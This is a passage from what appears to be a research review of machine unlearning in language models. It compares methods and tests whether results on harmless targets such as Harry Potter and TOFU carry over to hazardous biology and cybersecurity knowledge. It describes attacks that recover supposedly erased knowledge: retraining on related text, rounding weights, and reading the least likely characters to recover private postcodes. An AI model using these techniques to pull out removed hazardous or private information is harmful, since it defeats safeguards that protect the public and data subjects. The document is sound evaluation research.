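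After 30 steps of retraining, the unlearned model named another book by four of the ten authors. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about these authors named none, however long it was retrained on the same text. Ten authors is a small sample, but the control makes it very unlikely that the titles came from the retraining text.

Hu, Fu and colleagues think that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the links between words in place. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B to recite lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", made it forget them, and then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". Relearning "Anthony" also brought back "Mark" when the link between them was strong enough. The model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 tests if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% if it had appeared three times,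 and never if it had appeared once.

Related text worked much better than unrelated text. In the same experiment, retraining on lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and retraining on gibberish brought it back in 9%. Erased knowledge has also been recovered in hazardous domains.

### Secrets at the bottom of the list

A test can avoid teaching the model the answer by doing no training. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each one a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details, then used five common methods to make it forget some of them.

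After gradient ascent with a closeness penalty, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the letter or digit to which the model gave the *lowest* probability at each position. Gradient ascent had made the correct characters so unlikely that their low probability identified them, much as an unusually low probability can reveal the correct answer in TOFU.

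The team's error score for postcodes gives partial credit for each correct character, so the 97% may refer to characters rather than whole codes. Either way, guessing can't explain it, because someone who knew only the format would get about 7% of the characters right. An advantage of random data is that researchers can calculate how well a model without the knowledge would do, without training one.

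However, recovery doesn't prove that the information survived from the original training. Gradient ascent on a postcode would lower the probability of its characters even if the model had never learned it, so the unlearning itself may have put part of the postcode into the weights. That hardly matters to the person whose postcode it is, and by Deeb and Roger's definition such a model has not lost the information. But it does matter for judging whether unlearning erased the original memory, which one could check by applying the same method to people the model never learned about.

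### When compression undoes unlearning

Dorna and colleagues checked their scores by rounding model weights to four bits, a form of compression that leaves only 16 possible values within each block of weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that rounding could bring back up to 83% of forgotten knowledge.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that rounding a model's weights can reverse much of unlearning because unlearning changes each weight so little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest step between two rounded values is about 0.00084. They estimate that gradient ascent can move a typical weight by only about 0.0000022 without harming the model's other abilities, because it spreads its effect over eight billion weights. Most weights would therefore round to the same value as before unlearning.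 About one in 380 lies close enough to a rounding boundary to move to the next value, so some of the effect should survive.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. MANSU, the team's own method, finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, changes only those, and enlarges each change until it crosses a rounding step. The MMLU scores are for the models that had unlearned biology.

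| Method | Hazardous biology, before → after rounding | MMLU | Harry Potter text, before → after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | 60.3 | 36.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 → 31.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| … on three layers only | 54.7 → 57.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| NPO | 44.3 → 42.3 | 56.3 | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 → 25.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MANSU | 43.0 → 39.0 | 57.3 | 0.5 → 0.3 |

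These numbers don't support the paper's stronger claims. The paper says that rounding raised the scores of gradient-based methods by six or seven points, but the largest increase for biology was five, and it came from a model whose MMLU score had fallen to about chance, so it may be noise. The clearest rebounds were on cybersecurity questions with another model, Qwen-3-8B, where rounding raised SimNPO's score by 13 points. On the Harry Potter text, rounding brought back almost nothing. The comparison also lacks a score for the original model after rounding, which would show how much rounding changes the answers by itself.

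MANSU's scores never rebounded after rounding, but the method didn't remove all the knowledge. Llama still scored 39% on biology, well above chance, and Qwen scored 58%. Hu, Tian and colleagues found that rounding recovered little of the private information they tested, even though the least likely characters revealed much of it. A model that shows no rebound after compression may therefore still hold the knowledge.

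### Looking for the knowledge directly

It would be simpler to open the model and look, and Sadhu and colleagues propose a score for this. A technique called attribution estimates how much each connection inside the model contributes to an answer. They calculate these contributions before and after unlearning and add up the changes:

CAD = (sum of |before − after|) / (sum of |before|)

Each sum covers the connections that mattered for the answers the model was meant to forget. A score near zero means the model still computes the answer the same way, even if a later step redirects it. LUNAR, a method that redirects a model's activations, scored about 0.04 on biology. MANSU scored 1.14, and a version that changed a random set of layers scored 0.74.

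A high score can also come from general damage. SimNPO scored 1.43 on biology, higher than MANSU, but it halved the model's MMLU score. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a second score for changes elsewhere in the model. Deeb and Roger warn against relying on linear probes, which detect little in models treated with RMU although other tests show that the knowledge is there. In the discussion of his post, Roger was cautious about methods designed to do well on an internal measure. He put more trust in further training as a test, because it tends to reveal knowledge wherever it is in the model.

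In a very small network, researchers can read stored knowledge directly from the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reproduces standard unlearning methods in a two-layer network, which makes it possible to check whether a method removes a concept or only inhibits it, and how easily further training brings it back. Because a two-layer network is much simpler than a language model, it is better suited to explaining how a method can fail than to predicting how often it will fail in language models.

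### A model built to forget

The other way to handle the problem of relearning is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference, a twin model that never learned the target. Both models get the same further training, as in Dorna and colleagues' retraining check, so it no longer matters if the training text contains some of the answers.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this comparison to test a new design with one billion parameters. In certain layers of these models, called NULLs, some neurons form a shared backbone that is active for every text. The others are "sinks", and each source of text, such as an article or a group of related web pages, activates its own small selection of them. Forgetting a source means no longer using its sinks.

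Training separates facts between the sinks and the backbone without anyone specifying where each should be stored. When a fact appears in only one source, that source's sinks can learn it with little interference, while the backbone keeps receiving conflicting updates from all the other texts. Once the sinks have learned the fact, the backbone has little left to learn from it. Facts that appear in many sources build up in the backbone.

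For the Harry Potter test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and all seven novels. They sorted the web pages into 5,000 groups by topic and treated the novels as one more group. They trained its twin, a model of the same size, on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the model matched its twin in how well it predicted text from the books, how well it answered 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about them, and how easily an automated search could make it reproduce passages.

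They then trained both models on part of the books and measured how well each predicted the rest. The two improved at about the same rate. For comparison, they took an ordinary model that had learned the books and used NPO to make it forget them. The same training reversed the unlearning within ten steps. The twin improved far more slowly, so the training text can't explain why the knowledge came back so fast.

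This is the most convincing removal of Harry Potter so far, but the developer has to decide what counts as a source before training begins, and Ghosal and colleagues don't know how to handle a request that cuts across those sources. They also haven't tested larger models or the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. General ability was about the same as in a standard model, averaging 56.0% and 55.5% on four benchmarks. But both models scored close to chance on WinoGrande, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss.

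The Harry Potter sinks also stayed in the weights during these tests. Anyone with the weights could switch the sinks back on, so a developer who publishes them would have to set these neurons to zero permanently. Ghosal and colleagues describe this option but tested only switching the sinks off temporarily. Deletion might affect other sources, because sources can share sinks. In a second experiment, they treated about six million Wikipedia articles as separate sources, and each article used 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer, so each sink served about 75,000 articles on average.

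In the Wikipedia experiment, turning off an article's sinks made the model lose facts found only in that article but keep those that appeared elsewhere, as a model retrained without it would. This is ideal for an author who wants a text withdrawn, but it would be a serious weakness when removing hazardous knowledge, which many sources may repeat. A developer could group all the dangerous texts into one source, though this would require finding them first.

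### A filtered model as the hazardous counterpart

For hazardous biology, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come closest to an otherwise identical model that never learned the target knowledge. The team further trained these models on texts about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. Because the team had left the knowledge out from the start, the filtered models had to learn it from scratch rather than recover it.

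That gives the relearning test a baseline in the domain where it matters most. But the baseline is specific to these models, and a larger model with more general biology knowledge might learn the same material faster.

### Distillation after unlearning

Scores that compare only a model's outputs with those of a reference model retrained without the unwanted material, such as TOFU's forget quality, can't establish that knowledge was removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the outputs of one that had never learned the unwanted material. In principle this is ideal unlearning, and Eldan and Russinovich tried to approximate it with their generic predictions. But a few steps of further training brought the unwanted ability back.

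One proposed remedy is distillation, in which a new model with random weights learns to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns from the old model's outputs, so abilities that the old model only suppresses don't carry over. Training a new model takes a lot of compute. A proposed variant called UNDO uses less by adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the copy by training it to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the forgetting more robust, but the repair then takes more compute.

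On small artificial tasks in language and arithmetic, the strongest version of UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation, a modest reduction. The larger benefit is that it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. But the new model learns by imitating the unlearned model's outputs, so if those probabilities revealed a secret in the way the postcodes did, the new model might learn that pattern too.

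### What only harmless or small targets allow

The most complete controls depend on invented material. Hu, Tian and colleagues had to invent their private records because privacy law prevents researchers from using or publishing real ones. This let them know exactly how well guessing would do. Controls for the birthdays and the TOFU authors are similarly easy to make.

Splitting the facts works on real knowledge, including hazardous subjects, and on models of any size that researchers can fine-tune. But the facts must be independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785, mostly by discarding any that looked remotely similar to another. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. It therefore leaves out part of what unlearning is supposed to remove, since someone planning an attack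 would need skills and connected procedures as well as separate facts.

A twin model is possible for any subject in principle, but the compute needed to train one grows quickly, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, each of O'Brien and colleagues' main training runs took about 1,000 times as much compute as the Harry Potter model with sinks. To repeat the comparison for a leading commercial model, a developer would have to train a second copy of it just as the control.

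## Do methods rank the same on harmless and hazardous material?

Tests on hazardous subjects have fewer controls than tests on invented material, so it would be convenient to choose a method on a harmless testbed and then use it on knowledge about weapons. That only makes sense if methods rank in much the same order on both. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, which introduced ELM, allows a small comparison because it tests both ELM and RMU on WMDP and on Harry Potter.

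### Writing like a novice

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) relies on the fact that a language model predicts different words for different kinds of writer. The team takes a text about bioweapons and runs the original model on it with a prefix saying that an expert wrote it, then with a prefix saying that a novice did. The edited model learns to match this target:

p_target ∝ p × (p_novice / p_expert)^η

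Here p is the original model's probability for a possible next word with no prefix, and p_novice and p_expert are its probabilities with the novice and expert prefixes. The constant η sets the strength of the erasure, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the next word in a text about Harry Potter is the name of Hagrid's giant spider. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the original model gives "Aragog" a probability of 0.60 and "Charlotte" 0.10. With the expert prefix these become 0.80 and 0.05, and with the novice prefix 0.20 and 0.15. If η is 1, "Aragog" gets 0.60 × (0.20/0.80) = 0.15 and "Charlotte" gets 0.10 × (0.15/0.05) = 0.30, so the edited model learns to give the wrong name twice the probability of the right one.

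The team set η to 500. If the formula is applied exactly, a word that is 1% more likely with the novice prefix has its weight multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The target therefore heavily favours a few novice-sounding words, which may be why smaller models trained on this loss alone wrote gibberish about the erased subject. For those models, the team added a loss that trains them on fluent text generated from the same target, including a stock sentence that proposes a change of topic. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter models didn't need this extra loss.

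Without a penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain texts, ELM cut Zephyr-7B's MMLU score to 23.6%, no better than guessing. ELM also restricts its changes to small add-on matrices in layers 4 to 7, because changing those layers freely erased slightly more biology knowledge but cut MMLU to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% under the restriction.

### RMU on Harry Potter

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU scored almost the same. RMU lowered the biology score from 64.4% to 30.5%, and ELM lowered it to 29.7%. Their cybersecurity scores were 27.3% for RMU and 27.2% for ELM. The two methods differed widely on the Harry Potter test, which used Llama-2-7B-chat and a four-option version of Lynch and colleagues' two-choice trivia questions. The last column measures how poorly a separate model predicts the edited model's writing, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

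| Method | Harry Potter questions (%) | MMLU (%) | Unpredictability of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| WHP model | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

The team tried 18 combinations of settings for RMU, using three choices of layers, two weights for the retain loss and three learning rates. They called this a large search but said a more thorough one might be needed. They also used a different copy of the novels for RMU, because RMU did much worse with the copy they had used for ELM.

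The team did not test any method on the same model with both targets, so differences between the starting models could explain why RMU seemed to work on hazardous biology but not on novels. The team's biology results on other models make the Harry Potter result look less unusual. The table gives the percentage of the original above-chance score that each method removed. RepNoise trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise.

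| Target and model | RMU | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B-chat | 37 | not tested | 68 |
| Biology, Zephyr-7B | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Biology, Mistral-7B | 80 | 76 | 91 |
| Biology, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54 | 25 | 84 |
| Biology, Llama-3-8B | 47 | 36 | 82 |

RMU removed only slightly more knowledge of biology from Llama-3-8B than of Harry Potter from Llama-2. Its best result came from a copy of Zephyr that RMU's inventors had tuned and released themselves. The ELM team had to find the settings for every other model. On Mistral-7B, their settings removed most of the biology knowledge but also cut the MMLU score from 59.7% to 27.1%.

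The fluency scores also suggest that RMU had little effect in the Harry Potter test. The score hardly changed there, whereas on Zephyr it rose from 6.0 to 24.8 because RMU's disruption of the activations made text about the erased subjects much harder to predict. A stronger setting might have erased more of Harry Potter, but it might also have damaged the model.

ELM came first or tied for first in every row, so in this paper the order of ELM and RMU held across both targets. But ELM led by a wide margin on Harry Potter and barely at all on Zephyr, so someone who had seen only the Harry Potter results would have overestimated its advantage on Zephyr.

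### An earlier test on both targets

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had already tried one idea on both Harry Potter and WMDP. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, is an addition to other unlearning methods. During training, an automated attacker makes small changes to the model's activations that bring the unwanted answer back, and the model learns to avoid that answer despite the changes. With δ for the attacker's changes and θ for the model's weights, the two sides solve

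attacker: choose δ to minimise loss(unwanted answer)

model: choose θ to minimise loss(wanted answer), with δ applied

The size of δ is limited because an attacker who could make changes of any size could force almost any output. The team usually applied the changes at four evenly spaced layers.

The Harry Potter experiments used a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that also trains the model away from the original novels. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) lowered the familiarity score from 0.066 to 0.034 under jailbreaks, and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the books. The MMLU score fell by almost two points. On Zephyr, adding LAT to gradient ascent lowered the hazardous biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%, and adding it to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%.

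The same addition helped on both the harmless target and the hazardous one. But Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to the Harry Potter method only on Harry Potter, and to gradient ascent and RMU only on WMDP, so their results can't show whether those methods would rank the same on both.

They also ran a relearning test, but only on WMDP. They trained each model up to 20 times on two of the texts it was meant to forget. After this, the gradient ascent model scored 63.0% on biology, slightly more than Zephyr had scored before unlearning. RMU recovered to 50.3%, or 43.0% with LAT. Across both methods and both subjects, the models without LAT regained about 75% of what they had lost, and those with LAT about 60%. We can't tell from the Harry Potter scores whether LAT would have slowed relearning there too.

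### Scores side by side

More recent comparisons cover more methods, but few report comparable scores on both kinds of material. The table combines results from four studies already discussed. Sadhu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for both their targets. Dorna and colleagues tested TOFU on a one-billion-parameter model, while Diamant and colleagues tested biology on Llama-3-8B. The last column gives Hu, Kale and colleagues' scores for questions the model should still answer. Lower scores are better in the Harry Potter and biology columns, and higher scores are better in the others.

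| Method | Harry Potter text (Sadhu) | Biology (Sadhu) | TOFU, with / without privacy (Dorna) | Biology, direct / under pressure (Diamant) | Retained answers, TOFU / WMDP / RWKU (Hu, Kale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 26.0 | – | – | 0.32 / 0.23 / 0.25 |
| … on three layers | 0.0 | 54.7 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 1.3 | 44.3 | 0.15 / 0.69 | 29.5 / 54.2 | 0.52 / 0.19 / 0.19 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 26.1 / 60.1 | – |
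| MANSU | 0.5 | 43.0 | – | – | – |
| RMU | – | – | 0.52 / 0.53 | 25.0 / 28.1 | – |
| SCRUB | – | – | – | – | 0.48 / 0.33 / 0.33 |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Sadhu and colleagues' five methods are the best case for calculating one because the team ran them all on the same model.

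The lowest biology score gets rank 1. On Harry Potter, three methods tie at zero, so each gets 2, the average of the ranks 1, 2 and 3. The average rank on both targets is 3. The calculation multiplies each method's distance from 3 on biology by its distance from 3 on Harry Potter:

| Method | Rank on biology | Rank on Harry Potter | Product of distances from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 1 | 2 | (−2) × (−1) = 2 |
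| Gradient ascent | 2 | 2 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 |
| MANSU | 3 | 4 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| NPO | 4 | 5 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Gradient ascent on three layers | 5 | 2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 |

The products add up to 3. The squared distances add up to 10 on biology and 8 on Harry Potter, which gives

ρ = 3 / √(10 × 8) ≈ 0.34

The agreement is weak and rests on only five methods. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would still occur by chance 30% of the time. Most methods also tied with a perfect Harry Potter score, so that score can't help anyone choose among them. Gradient ascent on three layers was one of the tied methods, yet it left more biology knowledge in the model than any other method.

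These ranks also don't account for damage to the model's general knowledge. SimNPO and ordinary gradient ascent removed the most biology knowledge, but both left MMLU accuracy close to chance, so neither would be useful in practice.

Only three methods, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, appear in both Dorna's and Diamant's results, and the sign of the correlation between the two rankings depends on which scores are used. When the TOFU score includes privacy, its ranking correlates positively with the ranking on direct questions about biology (0.5) and negatively with the ranking on questions under pressure (−0.5). Leaving privacy out reverses both signs. Three methods can be ordered in only six ways, so I would not draw conclusions from these correlations.

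Hu, Kale and colleagues report the only scores in which methods rank identically on a harmless benchmark and a hazardous one. On questions the model should still answer, SCRUB did best, gradient ascent second and NPO worst on both WMDP, which is hazardous, and RWKU, which is harmless. On TOFU, which is also harmless, NPO did best. Models learn about RWKU's celebrities and WMDP's hazardous facts in pretraining, but learn about TOFU's fictitious authors in brief fine-tuning, so the origin of the knowledge may affect the ranking more than whether it is dangerous. But the match could be chance, since two unrelated rankings of three methods would agree one time in six.

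### Rankings that change within TOFU

If results on a harmless testbed don't predict results on a slightly different task in the same testbed, we can't expect them to predict how methods rank on WMDP. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, GUARD-IT, with 16 others on TOFU, using a single score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting and utility.

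On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a method called CEU had the highest score, 0.62, for forgetting 1% of a set of fictitious authors, but it completely destroyed the model's utility when the task was to forget 5%. On the three-billion-parameter model, UNDIAL forgot almost nothing in the 1% task but scored 0.64 in the 5% task, ahead of GUARD-IT's 0.61. The authors are fictitious in both tasks, so differences in how dangerous the material is can't explain either reversal.

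GUARD-IT itself leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it is answering. Before use, it sorts the texts to forget into groups and records the average activations for each group. A small separate model then compares every incoming question with these groups. If the question is similar enough to one of them, GUARD-IT turns the activations at one layer away from that group's direction:

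h_new = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction to avoid, α sets the strength, and the double bars denote length. For example, if h is (3, 4), v is (5, 0) and α is 0.2, subtracting αv gives (2, 4). This is shorter than h, so the last step stretches it to about (2.2, 4.5), restoring the original length of 5. Keeping the length constant avoids disturbing later layers.

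Turani and colleagues also tested GUARD-IT on hazardous material. On Zephyr, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU by less than a point; RMU did slightly worse on both. On MUSE's novels, its retained-knowledge score was 69.6, compared with 74.5 for the retrained reference and at most 52.7 for the gradient-based methods. On MUSE's news articles, it matched the reference on wording but removed too much of the content, scoring 0.7 against the reference's 33.1.

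The same GUARD-IT design worked on invented authors, novels and hacking. This is weak evidence that a model stores those kinds of knowledge in similar ways, because GUARD-IT first detects whether a question is about the target subject and intervenes only if it is, so it would work on any material with a recognisable subject. It also only suppresses the knowledge, as an output filter does.

### How much of the difference is tuning?

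RMU's results on Llama-3-8B varied widely between teams, even though the material, method and model were nominally the same. After unlearning with RMU, the ELM paper reported 49.4% accuracy on hazardous biology, Diamant and colleagues reported 25.0%, and Zhu and colleagues, using the official WMDP texts, reported 27.8%.

RMU did almost the same damage to general knowledge in both tests, so Diamant and colleagues don't seem to have applied it more strongly. MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1% in the ELM paper and from 60.1% to 40.2% in Diamant and colleagues' test. Yet RMU removed less than half of the above-chance biology score in the ELM paper and all of it in Diamant and colleagues' test. The teams may have used slightly different tests or versions of the model, since the starting scores differ by two points, but that difference is too small to explain a 24-point gap in biology scores.

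That gap is larger than the 20 points between RMU's scores on Harry Potter and on Zephyr's biology. Differences in tuning could therefore explain all of RMU's apparent weakness on Harry Potter, though only a better search on Harry Potter could confirm this. The ELM team's search on WMDP also kept one important setting fixed, the size of the activations that RMU trains the model to produce on the forget texts.

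Results on Mistral-7B are similar. Zhu and colleagues lowered the biology score to 30.9% with RMU and lost about 5% on general tests, while the ELM team lowered it to 33.5% but was left with a model that could barely hold a conversation.

Authors also have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalising a word more heavily the more confident the model still is of it, and reports a better trade-off than existing methods on benchmarks including MUSE and WMDP. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) claims state-of-the-art results with a different method on MUSE's novels and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. When a new method comes first on both targets in its own paper, that is weak evidence that rankings carry over from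 harmless to hazardous material. The order of the older methods would be more informative, because nobody in the comparison had a stake in them.

Zhong and colleagues also point out that a difference in text format can easily be mistaken for an effect of the subject. Training texts may be long passages for one goal and short questions and answers for another. On MUSE's novels, the researchers compared the directions of the weight changes needed for three goals: forgetting the target, keeping neighbouring knowledge and resisting attacks. The similarity was only 0.04 to 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. It was much higher after they rewrote all the texts as questions and answers. TOFU supplies questions and answers, while WMDP supplies scientific papers and code, so switching between them changes both format and subject.

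In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) made the most careful attempt to remove the effect of tuning from the comparison. They tested seven methods on eight tasks, including TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and tried about 2,400 settings in total. For each method, they plotted the most utility it could keep at every level of forgetting and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 means the method reached the forgetting target with no loss of utility. Comparing areas avoids having to pick a single setting for each method, a choice that can change the ranking.

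Their own method, PINT, had an average area of 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. PINT was the best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight tasks, but another method beat it by more than 1% on each of the other two. The team used models with one billion parameters for TOFU and seven billion for MUSE and WMDP, so their comparison reduces the effect of tuning but doesn't isolate the effect of the material.

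The choice of score also mattered within a single task. On MUSE's news articles, every method removed at least a third of the model's utility before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained reference. When the goal was only to stop the model from reciting the articles, PINT reached the reference's level while keeping 91% of the model's utility, gradient ascent 83% and RMU 68%.

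Some evidence suggests that the material matters even when the tuning stays the same. As a check on its method, the ELM paper replaced the novice-based target with a random one. Zephyr's cybersecurity score still fell from 44.3% to 28.7%, but its biology score fell only from 64.4% to 57.9%. Both subjects are hazardous, yet the random target removed 81% of the above-chance score in cybersecurity and 16% in biology. The paper also reports that biology took longer to erase with the full method, and suggests this was because the model already knew more of it. If so, how well a model knows a subject may be a better guide to how hard it is to erase than whether it is dangerous.

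### Forgetting a job but not a degree

Shkabrii and colleagues also built a harmless test, called bioS, of how well methods separate closely related knowledge, which is the difficulty with hazardous biology. They invented 1,024 people and assigned each person one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Exactly 16 people have each combination, so knowing a person's major doesn't help to predict their occupation. After teaching these facts to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors.

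PINT is designed for this kind of separation. To continue a memorised text, a model's final activations must carry information about the next word. PINT reduces that information with the loss

L = λ × HSIC(Z, X) + L_retain

Z is the final activations before each word to forget, and X is the word itself. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, is high when positions with the same next word tend to have similar activations. With PINT's similarity measures, it is zero exactly when the activations and the next words are statistically independent. L_retain keeps activations on the retain texts close to their original values, and λ sets the strength of forgetting.

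The researchers prove that lowering HSIC limits how much the model can still recite:

M − M₀ ≤ C × √HSIC(Z, X)

M is the share of forgotten words that the model predicts correctly. M₀ is the share it would get right if the true next words were shuffled at random, which accounts for common words such as "was". C depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change as its activations change. The limit applies only to reciting the text word by word, so another question could still draw out the same fact.

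RMU can also meet PINT's goal by making all the activations on the forget texts alike, but this erases every other distinction too. Suppose an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After RMU, the model would have to treat both parents alike, while PINT can leave them distinct as long as the activations don't reveal the real answers. In TOFU, one PINT model described the father as an actor and the mother as a professor of literature.

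On bioS, both methods brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. PINT kept 97% accuracy on majors, but RMU's accuracy fell from 99% to 19%, even after the team tuned its layers and other settings.

In the bioS test, the model lost about 92% of its above-chance score on majors after RMU. In the WMDP experiment, Zephyr lost 97% of its above-chance score in virology when RMU was used to make it forget hazardous biology. This is the clearest case of a harmless test reproducing a weakness seen on hazardous material, probably because the material to forget is so close to the material to keep. The bioS result is in one way worse for RMU, because the retain set included the majors of people whose occupations had to be forgotten, whereas the WMDP retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles.

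It is less clear whether PINT's advantage carries over to hazardous material. On Llama-3-70B, PINT lowered the hazardous cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% while MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. But the MMLU average could hide a large loss in a single subject, as it did for RMU on Zephyr. PINT's scores on virology and computer security after unlearning would show whether it can separate hazardous knowledge from related harmless knowledge as well as it separates jobs from degrees.

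## What may be inferred about safety from a harmless testbed?

Few harmless testbeds resemble hazardous knowledge as closely as bioS does. How far a result from unlearning a novel applies to weapons knowledge depends on how the novel differs from that knowledge, and on whether the result concerns an unlearning method or the test used to check it.

### How hazardous knowledge differs from a novel

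Eldan and Russinovich had doubts about extending their method to non-fiction. They wrote that the distinctive names and expressions in the Harry Potter books may have helped, since the method works by finding and replacing such words. Non-fiction has fewer of them, and they didn't know whether the technique could remove the abstract ideas it conveys. They had also relied on GPT-4's familiarity with the series to build their dictionary. Early experiments suggested that a model could pick out the key terms of an unfamiliar text, but they left a proper study for later.

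Vaccine researchers use the same names of viruses and enzymes that appear in texts on hazardous biology, so these words identify a text as virology without showing that it is dangerous. "Quidditch", by contrast, hardly ever appears outside discussions of Harry Potter, so a model that stops responding to it loses little else.

In one respect, the Harry Potter novels may be harder to unlearn than a laboratory technique described in a few specialist papers. Eldan and Russinovich point out that Harry Potter is so common in training data that a slight hint in a prompt can set off a series of associations. The laboratory technique probably has fewer associations to break.

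Some information is dangerous enough to leave out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. Most hazardous knowledge also has legitimate uses. A model may even need it to behave safely, whereas it can forget Harry Potter without becoming less safe. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them.

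A model also can't work out the name of Hagrid's spider from general knowledge, so it can't give the name once that fact is gone. Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities are different, because a model might rebuild a method of attacking software from basic programming concepts, or find another way to make a chemical after forgetting the first. They distinguish between knowledge, such as a specific fact, and capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, none of which has to be dangerous on its own.

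Barez and colleagues offer little experimental evidence of how often a model would rebuild missing knowledge from what it still knows. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data kept their general knowledge but did poorly on questions about the removed material, so models of that size don't automatically rebuild it. A larger model that reasons at length before it answers might do better.

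Attackers also have more reason to extract weapons knowledge from a model than the plot of Harry Potter, which they can get by buying the book. Someone looking for weapons knowledge may be willing to spend months on a model, and may have its weights. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text brought hazardous knowledge back.

Finally, a leak of hazardous knowledge could do far more harm than a leak of harmless test material. If a model reveals a detail of a novel in one answer out of a thousand, the publisher loses almost nothing, and the average score describes the harm well enough. With weapons knowledge, the worst answer may matter more than the average, because even a single fact, though rarely enough to carry out a procedure, could be the one a particular user was missing.

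### How much should a pass on a novel count?

Because of these differences, it is risky to assume that a method that worked on a novel will also work on hazardous knowledge. Passing the test on the novel can still be some evidence that it will, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much.

Suppose someone thinks a new method has a 20% chance of removing hazardous knowledge. Suppose also that a Harry Potter test would pass 90% of the methods that can do this and 60% of those that can't. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 methods, 20 would work on hazardous knowledge, and 18 of those would pass the test. Of the other 80, 48 would pass. Only 18 of the 66 methods that pass would therefore work on hazardous knowledge:

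P(works | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

The pass raises confidence that the method works only from 20% to about 27%, because an assumed 60% of methods that don't work also pass. That 60% may be too low. In Sadhu and colleagues' comparison, all five methods did well on Harry Potter, including one that left much of the hazardous biology knowledge in place. If methods that don't work pass as often as those that do, a pass gives no information about whether a method works.

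Passing more tests of the same kind may add little confidence, because harmless testbeds often miss the same failures. A method that only suppresses answers could pass on novels, invented authors and celebrities for the same reason each time. Even if the results were independent and each test had the pass rates above, it would take four passes to raise confidence above 50%.

### How much should a failure count?

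With the same invented numbers, a failure seems much more informative than a pass. Only 2 of the 34 methods that fail would work on hazardous knowledge, so a failure lowers confidence in a method from 20% to about 6%. This assumes that nearly every method that would work on hazardous knowledge passes the test.

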